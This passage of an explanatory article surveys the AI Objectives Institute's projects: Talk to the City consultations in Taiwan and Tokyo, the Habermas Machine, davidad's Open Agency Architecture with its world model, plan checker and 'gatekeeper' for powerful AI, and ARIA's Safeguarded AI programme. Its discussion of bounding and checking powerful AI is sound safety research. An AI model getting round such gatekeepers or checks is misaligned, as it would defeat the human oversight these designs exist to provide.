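Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told Turan that ministry staff were also using transcripts from two face-to-face workshops to align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. But people had done much of the work on those transcripts by hand, and Talk to the City could not yet import the videos, so any effect the workshops had on TAIDE can't be attributed to the tool.

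Recursive Public, a project to set priorities for AI, used Talk to the City on data from Polis. The Taiwanese civic technology community g0v records that the consultation project vTaiwan worked on Recursive Public with the tool's developers. According to *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), the organizers summarized the first discussions with a language model and mapped the arguments with Talk to the City. They then held a deeper deliberation on one of the priorities, which produced policy guidelines. The summaries were therefore used in the project's next step, but producing guidelines doesn't mean that a government or company decided to follow them.

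The Mina Foundation planned to combine the tool with votes on proposals. Fewer than half of its members took part in the trial, and many voted without giving reasons, so the report was sparse. Turan and McKenzie suggested that an AI interviewer might draw out fuller answers.

The tool had its largest public role in Japan. In May 2024 the engineer Nishio tried it on a government consultation about AI and copyright and extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people, according to Nishio's *Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation* (2024). Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, then ran for governor of Tokyo on what he called "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting a candidate's views. Tang has said Anno used Talk to the City and Polis to crowdsource his campaign. That October, Nippon TV used the tool to map more than 38,000 election posts, according to Nishio's *A Review of the House of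 Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening*.

Anno lost the election, but the Tokyo government took him on as an adviser and tried broad listening on its strategy for the 2050s. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's summary, *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, reports that officials analyzed 27,915 opinions with AI and revised the draft's policy areas based on the results. They added an area for young people, separated child-rearing from children, and split tourism off from culture and entertainment. In *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, Nishio named Talk to the City as one of the methods and noted that earlier long-term strategies had no tourism category. Many people had written about tourism, some with ideas for making Tokyo more attractive and others worried about underinvestment in infrastructure.

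This is the best evidence that the tool helped to change an official document. But the change was to how the government organized its policies, and a new heading doesn't show whether tourism received more money or whether officials would have added the heading anyway.

The government also invited formal comments on the draft in early 2025. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *パブリックコメント*, its record of the replies, lists 582 points from 261 letters. One writer asked for a metropolitan children's centre in the city's western Tama area, and officials answered that they would refer to the comment in future. The old procedure reached far fewer people and often led to little, but officials did respond to particular requests.

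Anno's campaign provides a clearer example of a comment leading to a decision. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that someone suggested he support public funding for vaccinating pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and that he added this to his platform within a day. The suggestion came through GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared files, not through Talk to the City.

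Anno won a seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025, and his party, Team Mirai, has built its own successors to these tools. Its AI interviewer had conducted more than 8,200 interviews by that December. Another chatbot made it much easier to suggest changes to the party's manifesto by turning conversations into proposed edits. Version 1.0 of the manifesto attracted about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through this chatbot. The party accepted 190 of the suggestions sent through the chatbot, or about 2%, and 158 of the roughly 200 sent in other ways.

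### Unequal voices and missing exchange

The Tokyo opinions came from people who chose to send them, and the government's count includes some who live elsewhere. The institute says its tool assumes a sufficiently representative sample, so the organizer has to provide one. Using AI may make this harder. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Losing these sceptics would be a serious problem for a consultation on AI policy.

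Anno told Schneier and Sanders that he knows his users aren't a representative sample, so he uses the tools to discover a range of views, not to count votes. That is reasonable when the aim is to find something officials have overlooked, since one well-informed comment can be enough. But it doesn't justify setting a budget by how often people mention a topic. Sorting a report by number of claims encourages this mistake, because it puts the most talkative group's concerns first.

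Summaries can also misrepresent minority views. Turan and McKenzie warned that training a model to avoid offensive output may distort how it reports opinions that many people consider immoral. A similar concern applies to systems designed to find agreement. In the Habermas Machine experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model mediate between people who disagreed on subjects such as immigration and childcare. Participants wrote their opinions, the model drafted group statements, and a second model predicted which ones people would endorse. Participants then criticized the chosen draft, and the system revised it.

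The experiment involved 5,734 UK residents. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Group members' views also moved closer together, but Sharoff notes that they tended to move towards the majority's position, even though the revised statements included the minority's criticisms.

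This movement isn't clearly bad, since the majority may have had better arguments. But people's endorsement of a statement can't settle whether the movement is bad, because a statement can win wide approval by being vague about what divides them. In the union example, Ana and Dev might both endorse "Management should handle scheduling fairly" even though it leaves the rota as it is. Talk to the City can list their claims side by side, which makes it less necessary to hide the conflict.

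Unlike the Habermas Machine, which lets participants respond to a draft, Talk to the City normally takes one round of answers. Ana learns why Dev likes late changes only if she reads the report, and she can't reply through the tool. Tang told Turan that without the ability to find cruxes, the software would be "just a glorified focus group". *Computing Consensus* argues, in discussing Polis, that technologists who promise to save democracy with AI also promote a particular idea of what democracy is. Talk to the City fits well with the idea that democracy mainly means giving leaders better information, but less well with the idea that citizens should persuade each other.

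The institute acknowledges that the lack of dialogue is an intentional limitation and that automated analysis can't replace human discussion. Turan and McKenzie reply more constructively that the software is fast enough to summarize a discussion while it is still going on, so participants can use the summary in the next round. Recursive Public's second deliberation is an example, though organizers have to plan and pay for the extra round.

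Zaghouani proposes that participants also be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them, with extra challenges for members of underrepresented groups. The design is still a proposal, but Heal Michigan tried a simple form of it when participants reviewed the claims. Each had about 44 to check, though the burden could be much lighter in a mass consultation. Partway through the Tokyo exercise, the software had extracted 12,102 points from 11,622 opinions, so a typical contributor would have had only one to check. The organizers would need a way to contact contributors and enough staff to handle objections.

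## Institutional design, personal autonomy and work

A Talk to the City report shows an organization what its members think, but someone still has to use those opinions to make a decision. For that step, the AI Objectives Institute drew on the Open Agency Architecture, which consists of bounded, checked components that may each be a person, a group or an AI system.

### The Open Agency Architecture

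David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed the architecture in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted to use very powerful AI to protect humanity from other dangerous AI without having to trust a single opaque system, so he separated three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, making plans, and acting on them. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, who pointed out in *The Open Agency Model* that large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug need many skills coordinated over time. He thought merging the planning, management and auditing into one process would have large drawbacks and simplify nothing.

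The components share a world model, a formal description of what follows from each possible action. The planner gets its information only from this model. A checker then tries to prove that the plan stays within agreed limits, and the proof has to hold for a range of models because nobody knows which one is right. People review the model, the limits and the final plan before anyone carries it out.

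In May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, with davidad among them, published a roadmap for a much smaller version that institutions could use soon, for instance to allocate grants. Suppose a tenants' association has $12,000 to divide between a bike shed, a playground and roof repairs. Under the roadmap, the decision would go through four stages:

1. A language model turns a plain description of the decision into variables and constraints. Here these are three amounts, none below zero, that add up to at most $12,000.
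2. A council of experts writes down what is likely to happen under each option. This is the first, minimal world model.
3. Each member names the features they care about. The software proposes a way to measure each one, and the member sets its importance with a slider while watching the options change rank.
4. A program searches for the best bargain between the members.

The last stage uses Nash bargaining, which picks the option that maximizes the product of each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. In davidad's code for two people, "without an agreement" means that one of them, chosen at random, decides everything.

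Suppose Fay values each $1,000 spent on the bike shed at 1 and each $1,000 spent on the roof at 0.8. Omar values the playground at 1 and the roof at 0.8, and neither cares about the other's favourite. If a random member decided, each would have an even chance of 12 or nothing, which averages 6. Spending everything on the roof gives each of them 9.6, a gain of 3.6. The product of their gains is 12.96, and no other split gives a higher one, so the method's result is a compromise that neither would have picked alone.

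Now a second cyclist joins, with the same preferences as Fay. The random-decider baseline becomes 8 for each cyclist and 4 for Omar, and the best bargain moves $2,000 from the roof to the bike shed. That seems fair if the newcomer lives in the building, but not if Fay signed up her brother to get a better shed. The calculation is the same in both cases. Davidad conceded in Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which explains his proposal, that anyone adopting the architecture also has to say who gets bargaining power, whether that is a citizens' assembly, elected representatives or someone else.

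### Can a formal model capture what matters?

The bargaining program has no information about the building except the numbers it receives. If the playground would keep children off a busy road but nobody lists that as a feature, the program won't take it into account. The features people do list also need measures. The roadmap's example for fairness is the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount. If the tenants applied it to repair money, giving $1,000 to each of twelve flats would get a perfect score, even if only three of them had leaking ceilings. A tool meant to bring neglected values into a decision can therefore be subject to Goodhart's law itself.

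Davidad answers that people's informal judgments are "buggy and inconsistent" too, and that a formal specification doesn't have to contain everything they value. It only has to rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones. He compares this to the law, which has reduced harm by drawing increasingly clear lines around what counts as definitely bad. Kolly and Segerie give another of his examples, that keeping the sound below 80 decibels protects your hearing even if you don't understand music. Davidad would also have AI services search for outcomes that meet the written requirements but that people would hate, so that people could correct the requirements in time.

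This is a decent answer to davidad's original problem of avoiding catastrophe, but it works less well for the roadmap. Formal limits can rule out unacceptable options, but most of what a tenants' association or a grant-maker decides is a choice between options that are all acceptable. These choices depend entirely on trade-offs, and a model that leaves some of them out will recommend the wrong thing. The association could still use formal limits to ensure, for example, that no flat goes without heating, and settle the rest in a meeting.

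The roadmap's simplest way of collecting preferences makes this harder because people rate actions directly, without using the world model. Fay's 0.8 for the roof then includes her own guess about how soon it will leak. If she guesses wrong, the bargain will reflect her mistake, no matter how good the experts' forecasts were.

More detailed world models soon become too large. Turan and colleagues hoped to translate experts' estimates into PRISM, a modelling language that software can check exhaustively. But the format allows only a finite number of states, so modellers have to divide continuous quantities such as cost or temperature into steps. Ten quantities with ten steps each make ten billion combinations. Davidad and three others had spent a few days looking for better ways to choose the steps, and their results were promising when there were few quantities.

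Readers of Kolly and Segerie's explanation raised similar doubts about the full proposal. One asked whether guaranteeing something as simple as an accurate display of the programs running on a computer would require a model that includes every undiscovered security flaw in that computer. Another found it implausible that anyone could build a provably safe robot factory this way, and considered such a factory close to the minimum a useful system should manage.

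Davidad himself used to object that no proof about a model can guarantee anything about the world. He now thinks good enough models are plausible, provided they represent uncertainty as a range of possibilities rather than a single best estimate. This would help the tenants if they were unsure how long the roof would last, but it wouldn't help with the busy road, because the forecasts would still cover only the listed features.

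### The prototype and the ARIA programme

The institute said in 2023 that it was implementing a proof-of-concept prototype. About two years after davidad's proposal, a reviewer who had co-written *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* looked at the proposal's progress and recalled that people from the institute had "tried something at some point", but knew of nothing publicly available. No release or test result is easy to find now, so it is unclear whether the prototype worked, failed or turned into something else. The reviewer's main worry was that nobody had produced any prototypes, including a toy version of the video game Super Mario meant to demonstrate the mathematics.

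By then davidad was running Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme had a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. He no longer uses "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, though he still considers the programme an example of an open agency architecture. The programme's original aim, in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

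The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained why he had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for the programme. Commercial models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway, and he had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. The £18 million set aside for this work went into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

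Davidad handed the programme over to Nora Ammann in 2026, after almost three years, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). That May, Ammann wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI agents produce software, hardware and control systems with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027.

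One strand of the programme, for which ARIA has funded six teams, still addresses the questions closest to the institute's own. Ammann wants to know how diverse groups can deliberate over acceptable risks, and how to bargain between them when their preferences are only partly known. She also asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep them "broadly aligned with their interests". These are largely the roadmap's problems, and they remain open three years later. ARIA's funding is evidence that they are worth studying, but not that the institute's design solves them.

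Atlas Computing, a non-profit formed in October 2023, also took up part of the plan, raising nearly $1 million to build small prototypes around davidad's programme. Its chief executive, Evan Miyazono, had reviewed the institute's roadmap. By February 2026 it too had moved on, and Miyazono (2026), in *Atlas Computing updates*, described a new strategy of building organizations to tackle neglected obstacles to AI resilience.

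### Moral Mirror and Lucid Lens

A bargain between the tenants is fair only if Fay and Omar know what they want and nobody has misled them about the roof. The institute's work on human autonomy addressed these conditions with two tools for individuals.

Moral Mirror, also called Mindful Mirror, was a prototype journaling chatbot that helped people reflect on their lives and work out what they value. Suppose Fay writes that she turned down a promotion. The chatbot could reasonably ask "What were you afraid of losing?" or "What were you protecting?", but Fay would probably explain the same choice differently depending on the question. After a few weeks of such questions, it might be hard to tell whether her explanations were her own or shaped by the chatbot. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to differently worded versions and checking whether their stated values diverge.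 No such evaluation appears to have been published.

Lucid Lens was a browser plugin meant to show readers the source and intent behind what they see online, and to flag manipulation. A March 2024 listing in the Civic Tech Field Guide includes "StraightLines by Lucid Lens" among the institute's projects, but not Moral Mirror. No test of the plugin's accuracy is easy to find, and accuracy would matter a lot. If 50 of every 1,000 articles were manipulative, and a plugin caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag 45 manipulative articles and 95 others, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right.

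Those figures also assume that someone has already decided which 50 articles are manipulative. A charity uses a photograph of a hungry child to move people to give, and readers will disagree about whether that is manipulation. If the plugin's developers decide, they gain some of the influence over readers that they wanted to take away from advertisers. A plugin built on a commercial language model also inherits whatever standard that model's developer trained into it. Letting each reader set the standard avoids this, but readers already fooled by a source will probably tell the plugin to trust it.

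The institute seems to have known that the difference between assistive and deceptive behaviour was unsettled, since its 2023 post lists it as a research topic. The safest design would show readers facts they can check, such as who paid for an article or whether the same text appears on many other sites, and let them draw their own conclusions. It would miss manipulation by an honest-looking author with no hidden sponsor, but nobody would have to judge other people's motives.

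### Work

The institute's 2023 post discusses work in terms of decision-making. The institute observes that AI can have unusually direct social effects because it can enter decision systems that used to depend entirely on human labour. It also suggests Talk to the City as a tool for unions. The post contains no proposals on wages, retraining or job losses.

A union that understands its members better can ask for the right things, but whether it gets them depends on what each side can do without the other. Suppose an employer and its workers produce 100 together, and each could get 20 elsewhere. Nash bargaining, the roadmap's own method, splits the remaining 60 equally, so each side ends up with 50. If AI lets the employer make 60 without the workers, only 20 remains to split, and the workers' share falls to 30, even though they are as productive as before and their union may be better informed.

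Starting from a random decider, as davidad's code does, would still give each side 50. But an employer who can make 60 alone has no reason to accept 50. Protecting workers in this position requires changing the alternatives to a deal, for example through a law, a strike fund or an income that doesn't depend on the job. None of the institute's tools does this.

### Other projects and the institute's later course

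Three further projects applied the institute's ideas on a larger scale. The AI Supply Chain Observatory was to give early warning of supply chain disruptions and trace their causes. Transformative Simulations Research would use wargames and computer simulations to explore how people might respond to sudden advances in AI. "Markets as Learning Optimizers" compared optimization in AI and social systems. This made it the natural place to test the claim that markets are optimizers, which critics had disputed since 2021. Published findings from these projects are hard to find, so their outcomes are unknown.

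In 2024, the institute's staff wrote a research agenda with researchers from several other institutions on sociotechnical AI safety, which studies AI systems together with the people and organizations that use them. The agenda showed that some other researchers in the field shared the institute's broad approach, but it did not test any of the tools.

Colleen McKenzie, Turan's co-author on the evaluation of Talk to the City, succeeded him as executive director. The institute was still active in early 2026, though rather quiet. Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter* page lists issues in September and December 2024, June 2025 and February 2026. By March 2026 it was advertising for economists, engineers and writers under the slogan "Decode the incentives, steer the outcome". The search for economists suggests a return to Eckersley's original subject, the incentives that markets leave out.
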